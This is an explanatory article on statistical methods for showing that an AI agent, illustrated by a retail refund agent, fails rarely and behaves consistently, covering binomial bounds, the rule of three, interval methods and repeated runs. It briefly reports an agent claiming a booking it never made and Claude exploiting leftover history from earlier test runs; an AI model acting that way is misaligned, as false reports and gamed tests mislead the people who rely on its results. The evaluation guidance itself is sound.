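# Showing statistically that an AI agent fails rarely and behaves consistently

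## What a failure rate is and what a test can say about it

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as looking up a record or sending a message, and choosing each next step after reading the result of the last. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already offers agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Before such an agent starts work, someone has to decide whether its tests show that it makes mistakes rarely enough and does the same thing when it gets the same request twice. Both are statistical questions, because a test covers a limited number of requests and the agent may not behave the same way on every attempt.

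Suppose a retailer wants an agent to approve or refuse refund requests. The requests fall into twelve categories, such as unopened returns, damaged goods, duplicate charges and disputed deliveries, and a written policy determines which ones qualify for a refund. A decision is wrong if it approves a refund the policy forbids or refuses one the policy grants. The retailer's target rate, the highest share of wrong decisions it will accept, is 1%.

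### Agents, runs and populations

The retailer has to test the whole agent, because a language model can't issue refunds on its own. The agent consists of the model, its instructions, its tools and the harness, which is the software that runs the loop. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 runs of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, in which the information given to the agent affected its scores more than the size of the model did. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested. If the retailer rewrites the refund instructions after the test, it has a new agent whose failure rate nobody has measured.

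A test case is one refund request together with a rule for judging the decision. A run is one execution of the agent on one test case, and the retailer can run the same case as often as it likes. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a run failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, generally advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so for refunds the grader should check the payment system rather than the agent's closing message to the customer.

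The failure rate is the probability that a run on a task drawn from a stated population ends in failure. People often leave out the population, but the rate is meaningless without it. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of decisions wrong in eleven of the categories and 5% wrong in the twelfth, disputed deliveries. In an ordinary month, disputed deliveries make up 2% of requests, so the failure rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.3%. After Christmas they make up 20%, and the rate rises to almost 1.2%, which misses the target even though the agent hasn't changed. A test with equal numbers of cases from all twelve categories would put the rate at 0.6%.

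The population can also be the test cases themselves. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The retailer cares about requests that customers haven't sent yet, so its test cases matter only as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistics on the assumption that questions are drawn at random from a larger, unseen population. The retailer has to make that assumption true by the way it picks its test cases.

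### Two sources of chance

If the retailer tests 1,000 requests this week and 1,000 fresh ones next week, it will probably count a different number of wrong decisions. Part of the difference comes from the draw, since one batch may hold more hard requests. The rest comes from the agent, which may decide the very same request differently on another run. The first part is variation across tasks and the second is within-task variation. (In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) they go by "data variance" and "prediction variance".)

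Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, isolated the second source by holding the tasks fixed. They ran coding agents in twelve configurations on the same 500 software-repair tasks ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so repeating the same tests doesn't always give the same score. These figures don't apply directly to a refund agent, which must fail far less often than those agents did, because the spread shrinks as the failure rate approaches zero.

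For pass-or-fail results the split has a simple form. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the agent fails on task $i$. If the retailer draws $n$ tasks and runs each one $K$ times, the variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{nK}.$$

The first term is variation across tasks, and the second is variation between runs of the same task. Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

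Two agents can both fail 10% of runs in different ways. Agent A always fails on one task in ten and never fails on the others. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Variance across tasks | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance within tasks | 0 | 0.09 |
| Cases that succeed on all five of five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Cases that fail on all five of five runs | 10% | 0.001% |
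| Standard error from 100 cases with 10 runs each | 3.0 points | 0.95 points |

A test that runs each case once can't tell these agents apart, however many cases it includes. For both agents, each new request has a one in ten chance of a wrong decision, and the number of failures follows the same distribution. The difference appears only when the retailer repeats cases, as in the rows on five runs (pass^k is the share of tasks on which all $k$ runs succeed). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to plain accuracy scores for this reason.

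With Agent A, the retailer can look for the requests that always go wrong and send them to a clerk. But a customer it wrongly refuses gains nothing by asking again. Agent B has no such group of requests. An honest customer it wrongly refuses can resubmit, but so can a dishonest one. Someone who sends the same bad claim ten times has a 65% chance of at least one wrong approval.

The last row of the table concerns the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. An analyst who treats 100 cases with ten runs each as 1,000 independent results will report 0.95 points for both agents. For Agent A that is too small by a factor of three, because nine of the ten runs on each case only repeated the first result. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this mistake on real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming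 problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Pooling the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide for a claim about those 99.

Their models wrote code in a single step, and agents that work through many steps can look less like Agent A. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that lies across tasks. It is 1 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B, and Zhou and colleagues had found a median of 0.74. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for two models with web search. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where about 70% of the variance was between runs of the same question.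 A low value can also occur because the tasks are all about equally hard, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent is inconsistent. The average score doesn't show how the variance is split either. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored roughly 83%, though their answers to each question were steadier in one set than in the other. The retailer needs to run some cases more than once to learn where its own agent falls between Agent A and Agent B.

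### The binomial model

The standard calculation for a pass-or-fail test assumes that every run fails with the same probability $p$, that runs are independent, and that the grader is right. The number of failures $X$ in $n$ runs then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 1,000, the average is ten failures, and the chance of seeing four or fewer is 2.9%.

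Even when requests differ greatly in difficulty, every run has the same probability of failure if each case is a fresh random draw from the population and the agent runs it once. This is because, before the case is drawn, the chance of failure is the population average. The probability is no longer constant if the vendor updates the model halfway through the test.

Independence fails in less obvious ways. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make many runs fail together, and its engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history left by earlier runs. Related test cases are not independent either. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that treats questions as independent. Forty refund cases based on one customer's complaint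 give much less information than forty separate requests.

When the target failure rate is 1%, grading errors can outweigh every other source of error. If the agent gets 0.5% of decisions wrong and the grader also marks 0.5% of correct decisions as failures, the test will show a failure rate of about 1%. A grader that overlooks half of the wrong decisions makes a true rate of 1.6% look like 0.8%. Far bigger errors occur in practice. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of agents. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Binomial formulas take the grades as given, so they can't reveal faults like these.

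### What the 95% refers to

Suppose the retailer draws 1,000 requests, runs the agent once on each and finds four wrong decisions. The measured failure rate is 0.4%, but the retailer may have been lucky with the sample, and the true rate could be higher. If the true rate were 0.6%, 28% of such tests would have four or fewer failures, so the result is quite compatible with 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.91%, only 5% of tests would have so few. That makes 0.91% the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. It is one-sided because the retailer worries only that the true rate is higher than the measured rate.

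The bound is slightly below the target. With five failures, it would be 1.05%, and the retailer could no longer claim 95% confidence that the agent meets the target, even though the measured failure rate of 0.5% is half the target.

The 95% describes the method. If many retailers tested many agents and calculated their bounds this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their agent's true failure rate. The 95% is not the probability that this particular agent fails less than 0.91% of the time. Any one agent's failure rate is either under its bound or over it, and the calculation doesn't account for how likely good agents were in the first place.

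That omission can matter a lot. Imagine 1,000 candidate agents, of which 990 have a failure rate just over 1% and ten have a rate of 0.2%. The retailer gives each the same test and approves those with at most four failures in 1,000 runs. About 28 of the bad agents pass by luck, along with nine or ten of the good ones. Roughly three in four of the approved agents therefore miss the target, even though each has a correctly calculated 95% bound below 1%. To state the probability that a particular agent meets the target, the retailer would have to add an assumption about the candidates it started with. Bayesian methods make this assumption explicit.

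### Two wrong decisions

The consumer's risk is the chance that a test leads the retailer to approve an agent whose failure rate is unacceptable. The producer's risk is the chance that it leads the retailer to reject an agent whose failure rate is acceptable. The names come from factory inspection, where accepting a bad batch hurts the buyer and rejecting a good one hurts the manufacturer.

Approving an agent only when its 95% upper bound is no higher than the target keeps the consumer's risk to 5% at most. For the test of 1,000 requests, that means allowing four failures, and the consumer's risk is then 2.9% at worst. (It falls short of 5% because failures come in whole numbers; allowing a fifth would raise it to 6.6%.)

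The producer's risk depends on how good the agent is. An agent that gets 0.2% of decisions wrong fails this test about 5% of the time. One that gets 0.5% wrong, half of what the retailer allows, fails it 56% of the time. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an agent is worse than that, and a retailer that looks only at the consumer's risk may reject a good agent largely by chance. Allowing a fifth failure would cut the 56% to 38% but raise the consumer's risk. The retailer needs more test cases to lower both risks at once.

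The retailer can use calculations like these to choose the size of a test in advance, or to stop early in a sequential test, which checks the results as they come in. The calculations don't show whether the test cases resemble what customers send, so the retailer also needs samples of production traffic. Running the same case many times shows how much of the failure rate is within-task variation. Records of deployed systems reveal failures that the test writers didn't anticipate, but Anthropic points out that these problems reach users before the company hears of them.

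## Tests with no failures: the rule of three

A test needs at least 299 requests to show with 95% confidence that the refund agent meets its 1% target, and 299 are enough only if the agent makes no mistakes. The calculation is simple, but it holds only if the requests are a random sample and the engineers haven't already used them to improve the agent.

### How many clean runs it takes

An agent with failure rate $p$ decides a randomly drawn request correctly with probability $1-p$, and it decides $n$ of them correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it gets exactly 1% wrong, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 requests without a mistake, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence. Its chance of getting through 299 is just under 5%. The retailer wants a test that such an agent would pass at most 5% of the time:

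$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p$ = 1% the fraction is 298.07, which rounds up to 299. An agent with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass, so the consumer's risk never exceeds 5%. To get 99% confidence, the retailer replaces 0.05 with 0.01.

| Target rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
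| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A target ten times as strict needs about ten times as many runs. If a clerk takes five minutes to grade a decision, 299 cases take 25 hours and 29,956 take about 2,500. (The research institute RAND applied the same formula to the test miles of self-driving cars.)

Engineers who test parts and materials write the formula in terms of reliability, which is one minus the failure rate. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) uses "R95C90" for 95% reliability with 90% confidence, which takes 45 tests with no failures. The two percentages are easy to swap. In *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Collins (2010) writes that 29 runs with no failures, or 46 with one, establish 95% reliability with 90% confidence. Those numbers establish 90% reliability with 95% confidence.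 For 95% reliability, 29 runs with no failures give only 77% confidence.

A test can also be too small for any result to count as a pass. Collins works through a plan to show, with 99% confidence, that a failure rate is below 3% by running 100 trials. Even a perfect score isn't enough, because a system that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing all 100. The plan needs 152 trials. Similarly, a retailer with 200 refund test cases can't establish a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, even if the agent passes them all.

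### From the formula to the rule

Often the number of cases is already fixed, and the question is what a clean result on them is worth. Solving the same equation for $p$ gives the upper confidence bound:

$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. So $np$ is about 3 at the bound, and

$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

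After $n$ runs with no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about $3/n$. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$, because $\ln(0.01) \approx -4.605$. After 299 clean runs, the retailer can put the failure rate below 1.0% with 95% confidence, or below about 1.5% with 99% confidence.

The rule is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), although Louis had published on the same problem two years earlier. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the 1983 paper. Radiologists have long used a contrast medium, a substance that makes organs show up in scans. It causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new medium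 has a reaction. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old medium. If 167 patients were given the old medium, there would be a 78% chance that none of them had a reaction. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new medium is no riskier.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, yet the surgeons behind one series had already called the technique the method of choice. Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on a single study. A small series has a high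 bound because it contains little information, and they point out that the higher bound doesn't mean the operation is more dangerous.

The approximation is slightly too high, which matters only in small tests. For 20 clean runs, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%. For 299 runs, both are about 1%. Browne (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested $3/(n+1.7)$, which is within about 1% of the exact value for three or more runs.

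### The bound is not an estimate

After 299 runs without a failure, the measured failure rate is zero and the upper bound is 1%. Neither is a good estimate of how often the agent will fail, because zero is too optimistic and 1% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. A retailer that budgets for 1% of decisions to be wrong will probably set aside too much money.

A cautious overestimate of a failure rate can make a different risk look too small. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negative results, so by the rule of three the test's false-positive rate is at most 0.023%. With that upper limit and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% chance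 that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance, about three times as high.

They prefer to combine the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the failure rate before the test. For the contrast medium, they chose a prior with a mean equal to the old medium's risk, 0.15%, and a 95% probability that the new risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the risk has a 95% probability of being below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. Both calculations use the same data, so nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the new medium resembles the old one.

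The retailer could similarly assume that a new version of its refund agent is as good as the old one. That might be true, but the test is meant to find out whether it is. Choosing a prior that supposedly contains no information doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which such prior the retailer chooses. Winkler and colleagues tried several of the usual ones on the 167 patients, and the 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. For an approval decision, the rule of three has the advantage that nobody has to agree on a prior first.

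### The price of demanding perfection

A zero-failure test lets the retailer run fewer cases, but it often rejects good agents. An agent that gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, half the 1% allowed, passes the 299-case test only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would have to make about one mistake in 5,800 decisions, or 1/58 of the allowed error rate.

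The retailer can allow a failure or two if it tests more cases. With one permitted failure, an agent passes if it makes no mistakes or exactly one, so the condition becomes

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}\le 0.05.$$

The smallest $n$ that satisfies this at $p$ = 1% is 473. Each further permitted failure adds another binomial term on the left, which increases the required number of cases.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Highest passing score, as a failure rate | Chance that a 0.5% agent passes | Chance that a 0.1% agent passes |
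|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 46% | 99% |

Passing any of the four tests gives 95% confidence that the agent meets the 1% target. Allowing one failure instead of none requires 174 more cases, but it cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting an agent with a 0.1% failure rate from 26% to 8%. That seems worthwhile if the retailer expects an agent of that quality. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate has a less than even chance of passing even the longest of these tests. For such an agent, the retailer would need an acceptance sampling plan, which sets the size of the test from both the risk of accepting a bad agent and the risk of rejecting a good one.

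The retailer has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 299 clean runs, sees one failure, and carries on to 473, hoping to see no more. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time then has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Unlike this table, a sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the results.

### A published case: 604 out of 604

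*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a language-model system had no failures. The system translates plain-English descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language engineers use to specify a machine's parts and how they connect. A language model writes a first version, and a commercial program called SysIDE checks it for errors such as references to parts that don't exist. The model then uses the error messages to write another version, and this repeats until SysIDE finds no errors.

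LaVoie and colleagues ran 151 prompts from an existing benchmark on each of four language models, 604 cases in all. On the first attempt, 309 cases (51%) passed the checker. One round of repair raised the pass rate to 84%, and two rounds raised it to 94%. All 604 eventually passed, the slowest after eight attempts. They used the exact formula to put the failure rate below 0.495% with 95% confidence.

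They limit that figure to prompts like those in the benchmark, given to the same system with the same checker and the same mixture of four models. It covers only whether SysIDE accepts the output, so a file can pass and still describe the wrong machine. They didn't try any other checker, and they don't claim to have proved that the repair loop always succeeds.

The 604 results may also not be independent, because the test contains only 151 different prompts, and a prompt that causes one model to fail may well cause the others to fail. If the four models always passed or failed each prompt together, the test would amount to 151 independent cases and the bound would be 2.0%. That bound also applies to an engineering firm that uses just one of the models, whether or not the models fail together, because each model has 151 cases without a failure. The 0.495% bound is correct for a case drawn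 at random from the mixture of models if all 604 results are independent, but few users will want to know the mixture's failure rate.

The bound also depends on how many rounds of repair the system allows. Two of the 604 cases needed more than four rounds. With a limit of four, they would have been failures, and the bound would have been just over 1%, because a 1% bound with two failures requires 628 cases (see the table above).

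Here it is fair to count a case as clean even if the first seven attempts failed, because the checker is part of the system. A firm that installs the system gets the checker too, so faulty drafts never reach the engineer. The refund agent has no such checker. During a test, the grader has the right decision and could send wrong ones back, but in production nobody knows the right decision until a customer complains or an auditor looks. If the retailer reran each failed case until the agent got it right, it would be measuring a system that it can't deploy.

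### Clean runs that shouldn't count

The formula $(1-p)^n$ and ASTM's pass-or-fail plans both rely on the assumptions of the binomial model. A zero-failure test is especially vulnerable when those assumptions don't hold, because a single failure decides the result and a test without failures leaves nothing to investigate.

The worst violation is to test the agent on cases that the engineers used to develop it. Suppose an early version gets 3% of refund decisions wrong. It fails nine of 299 cases, the engineers add an instruction for each failure, and the agent then passes all 299. If the new instructions cover only those nine requests, the agent still gets about 3% of new requests wrong. It would pass 299 new cases only about once in 9,000 attempts, but it was certain to pass the old ones because the engineers kept changing it until it did. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1%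 for an agent whose error rate is about 3%.

The retailer can avoid this problem by keeping a separate set of cases that the engineers never see. If the engineers used 100 of the 299 cases during development, the retailer can discard those and apply the rule of three to the other 199, which gives a bound of 1.5%. When the agent fails on a held-back case and the engineers fix the fault, that case becomes a development case, and a retest needs new ones.

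Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Writing 300 realistic refund requests is tedious, so the retailer might write 60 and have a language model reword each one four times. If the agent decides all five versions of a request alike, the retailer has only 60 independent cases. The bound is then 4.9%, and an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 55% chance of passing. If rewording sometimes changes the decision, the effective number of independent cases is between 60 and 300. A test with no failures can't narrow that range, because it can't show whether failures cluster among versions of the same request, so it is safest to count only the 60 originals.

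Repeated runs of one case raise the same problem, although engineers who test hardware can sometimes count them as separate tests. In an example from the documentation of *reliability*, a software package for engineers, a manufacturer wants 95% confidence that 99.9% of its LEDs will survive a lifetime of switching on and off. It can test 2,995 LEDs for one lifetime each or 999 LEDs for three lifetimes each, because the example assumes that an LED is as likely to fail in its third lifetime as in its first. Repeated runs can't replace new cases for an agent that, like Agent A, always fails on the same requests. If such an agent fails on 1% of requests, it has a 37% chance of passing all 300 runs when 100 cases are run three times each.

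Agents sometimes crash, lose their connection to the payment system or run out of time, and someone has to decide what to do with those runs. Suppose the tester blames half of the agent's wrong decisions on technical trouble and replaces those runs with new cases. An agent that fails 1% of the time then appears to fail 0.5% of the time, and its chance of passing the 299-case test rises from 5% to 22%. Even an honest tester with 298 clean runs and one odd one would be tempted to find something wrong with the odd one, particularly when admitting the failure means grading another 174 cases under a stricter plan or starting again.

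The retailer should therefore write down before the test which runs it will exclude, and the reasons must be unrelated to whether the agent's decision was right. A power cut in the test laboratory is an acceptable reason. Slowness by the agent probably isn't, because a customer who waits for a refund that never comes would call that a failure. Publishing the number of runs started next to the number counted also helps. If the retailer started 310 runs and reports 299 clean ones, a reader can ask about the other eleven. If all eleven were failures, the measured failure rate would be 3.5%.

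## Confidence intervals for small test suites

If the retailer has only 50 test cases and the agent fails two, the measured failure rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. With so few failures, whether the range includes the 1% target depends on the method used to calculate it.

The ranges here are two-sided 95% intervals, which usually allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Their upper limit is therefore higher than the one-sided 95% upper bound from the same data.

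### Four intervals from the same 50 cases

The textbook method, the Wald interval, assumes that the measured rate $\hat p$ is normally distributed around the true rate:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p$ = 0.04 and $n$ = 50, the standard error is 0.0277, and 1.96 times that is 0.0543. The interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

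The Wilson interval also relies on the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from the true rate $p$ instead of the measured one. It contains every $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$. For $x$ failures, its two solutions are

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

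The first term is 3.92/53.84, or 7.3%, and the second is 6.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. Its centre is above the measured 4% because the formula in effect adds about two failures and two successes to the data.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which two or more failures in 50 would have a 2.5% chance, which is 0.5%. Its upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

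$$(1-p)^{50}+50p(1-p)^{49}+1225p^2(1-p)^{48}=0.025.$$

The solution is an upper bound of 13.7%. The one-sided version puts the whole 5% error probability on one side, which lowers the bound to 12.1%. The same one-sided method gave the 0.91% bound for four failures in 1,000 requests.

The fourth interval is Bayesian and starts from the Jeffreys prior, a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After $x$ failures in $n$ cases, the updated distribution is Beta($x$ + ½, $n$ − $x$ + ½), here Beta(2.5, 48.5). Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves 0.8% to 12.2%. If the retailer accepts the prior, it can say the failure rate has a 95% probability of being in that range.

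The Wilson interval is the only one of the four that excludes a 1% failure rate. That is weak evidence against the agent, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 9% chance of failing at least twice in 50 cases.

### How often each method is right

The coverage of a method is the probability that its interval contains the true rate. It should be 95%, but the actual value depends on the true rate and the number of cases. For a test of 50 cases, the binomial distribution gives these values:

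| Method | Interval for 2 failures in 50 | Coverage if the true rate is 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.4% to 9.4% | 39% | 87% | 92% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.8% to 12.2% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

The Wald interval does so badly when the true failure rate is 1% because 61% of such tests have no failures. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. More generally, when a test happens to have few failures, the estimate is too low and the interval is too short. The same problem occurs near 100%, with successes and failures reversed.

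A larger test doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true failure rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage is 94.5% with 591 cases and 79.2% with 592. When exactly one case fails, the interval's upper limit is 0.5006% with 591 cases, just above the true rate, and 0.4997% with 592, just below it. About 15% of such tests have exactly one failure, so the extra case lowers coverage by about 15 points. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate lie below it, which makes the agent look better than it is.

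Textbooks often say that the Wald interval is safe if the expected numbers of failures and successes are both at least five. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage can be as low as 87.5% even when this condition holds and the sample is very large. The retailer also couldn't check the condition, because it depends on the unknown failure rate.

People call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because it comes from the binomial distribution itself, which guarantees coverage of at least 95%. Coverage is usually higher because failures come in whole numbers. Suppose the true failure rate is 4% and the test has 50 cases. The interval is allowed a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side. Five or more failures have a 4.9% chance, which is over that limit, so the interval misses high only when there are six or more, which has a 1.4% chance. It can't miss low, because even a test with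 no failures has a 13% chance. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on the guarantee. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 cases or fewer. For larger tests they prefer the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which for 95% confidence adds roughly two failures and two successes and then applies the Wald formula. For two failures in 50 cases, it gives 0.4% to 14.4%.

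The retailer does need the guarantee when it approves an agent. With a one-sided Wilson bound, it would need only 268 clean cases instead of 299, but an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass 6.8% of the time, which exceeds the permitted consumer's risk. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the right choice for approval. Wilson is better for reporting how often an agent fails, because its interval is shorter and its coverage is usually close to 95%. The Jeffreys interval suits a retailer that wants a probability distribution for the failure rate, for instance to forecast losses. The Wald interval is adequate when failures and successes both number in the hundreds, but a good agent won't produce that many failures in a test of ordinary size.

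### What researchers recommend for language models

Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, and using the normal approximation to calculate the 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works for large tests with scores well away from 0% and 100%, such as his invented example of a model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 maths problems, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The method also handles partial credit, which the binomial formulas can't.

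Many newer tests are much smaller, because expert questions are expensive to write. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) cite a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks. To test the interval methods, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results from each rate at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). That made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the experiment five times.

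With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate their spread, also had coverage below the intended level. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the intended coverage even in the smallest tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend those two.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates, most of them far from 0 and 1, so it understates the problem for agents that rarely fail. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the Wald interval from 100 cases contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The simulation also favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the prior that the method assumes, which guarantees the right average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals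 generally did no worse than the normal ones and often did better. They give no number of questions above which the normal interval becomes safe, because that depends too much on the test.

### Repeated runs of one case are not new cases

If the retailer ran each of the 50 cases five times and entered $n$ = 250 in one of these formulas, the interval would be too narrow, because later runs of a case may only repeat the first result, as they do for Agent A.

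The design effect measures how much information is lost. Score each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so that its variance is $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is the same quantity as the intraclass correlation. The sum of $K$ runs of one task contains $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so its variance is

$$K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2=K\sigma^2\,[1+(K-1)\rho].$$

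Adding up $n$ independent tasks and dividing by $(nK)^2$ gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\,[1+(K-1)\rho].$$

The first factor is the variance the estimate would have if all $nK$ runs were independent. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size.

If the within-task correlation is 0.78, close to the median of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found for models writing code, five runs per task give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.12. The retailer's 250 runs then provide as much information about the failure rate as 250/4.12, or about 61, independent runs. Unlimited repeats of the same 50 tasks would raise that number only to 50/0.78, or about 64.

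If ten of the 250 runs fail, the measured rate is again 4%. A Wilson interval that treats all the runs as independent goes from 2.2% to 7.2%. With a sample size of 61 instead of 250, it goes from 1.2% to 12.2%, hardly narrower than the interval from one run of each case.

The retailer usually has to estimate the correlation from the same data. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which do this automatically. For $N$ runs in total, with $s_{ic}$ the score of run $i$ on task $c$ and $\bar s$ the overall average, the formula is

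$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them, so failures on the same task raise it more than failures spread across tasks. Suppose an agent runs 50 tasks five times each and fails ten of the 250 runs. If the failures come from two tasks that failed all five times, the clustered standard error is 2.8 points, the same as for two failures in 50 single runs. If they come from ten tasks that failed once each, it is 1.1 points. The ordinary formula gives 1.2 points in both cases.

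The same calculation applies to questions that are related but not identical. The benchmark MGSM asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, and Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring that gives a design effect of 3.5, so the correlation between answers to different versions of a question is about 0.28. The 2,500 answers therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

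Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them didn't have the right coverage in small simulated tests with related questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did, though it again had the advantage of a matching prior. For an approval test, the simplest solution is to run each case once and use the Clopper-Pearson bound.

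### More tasks or more repeats

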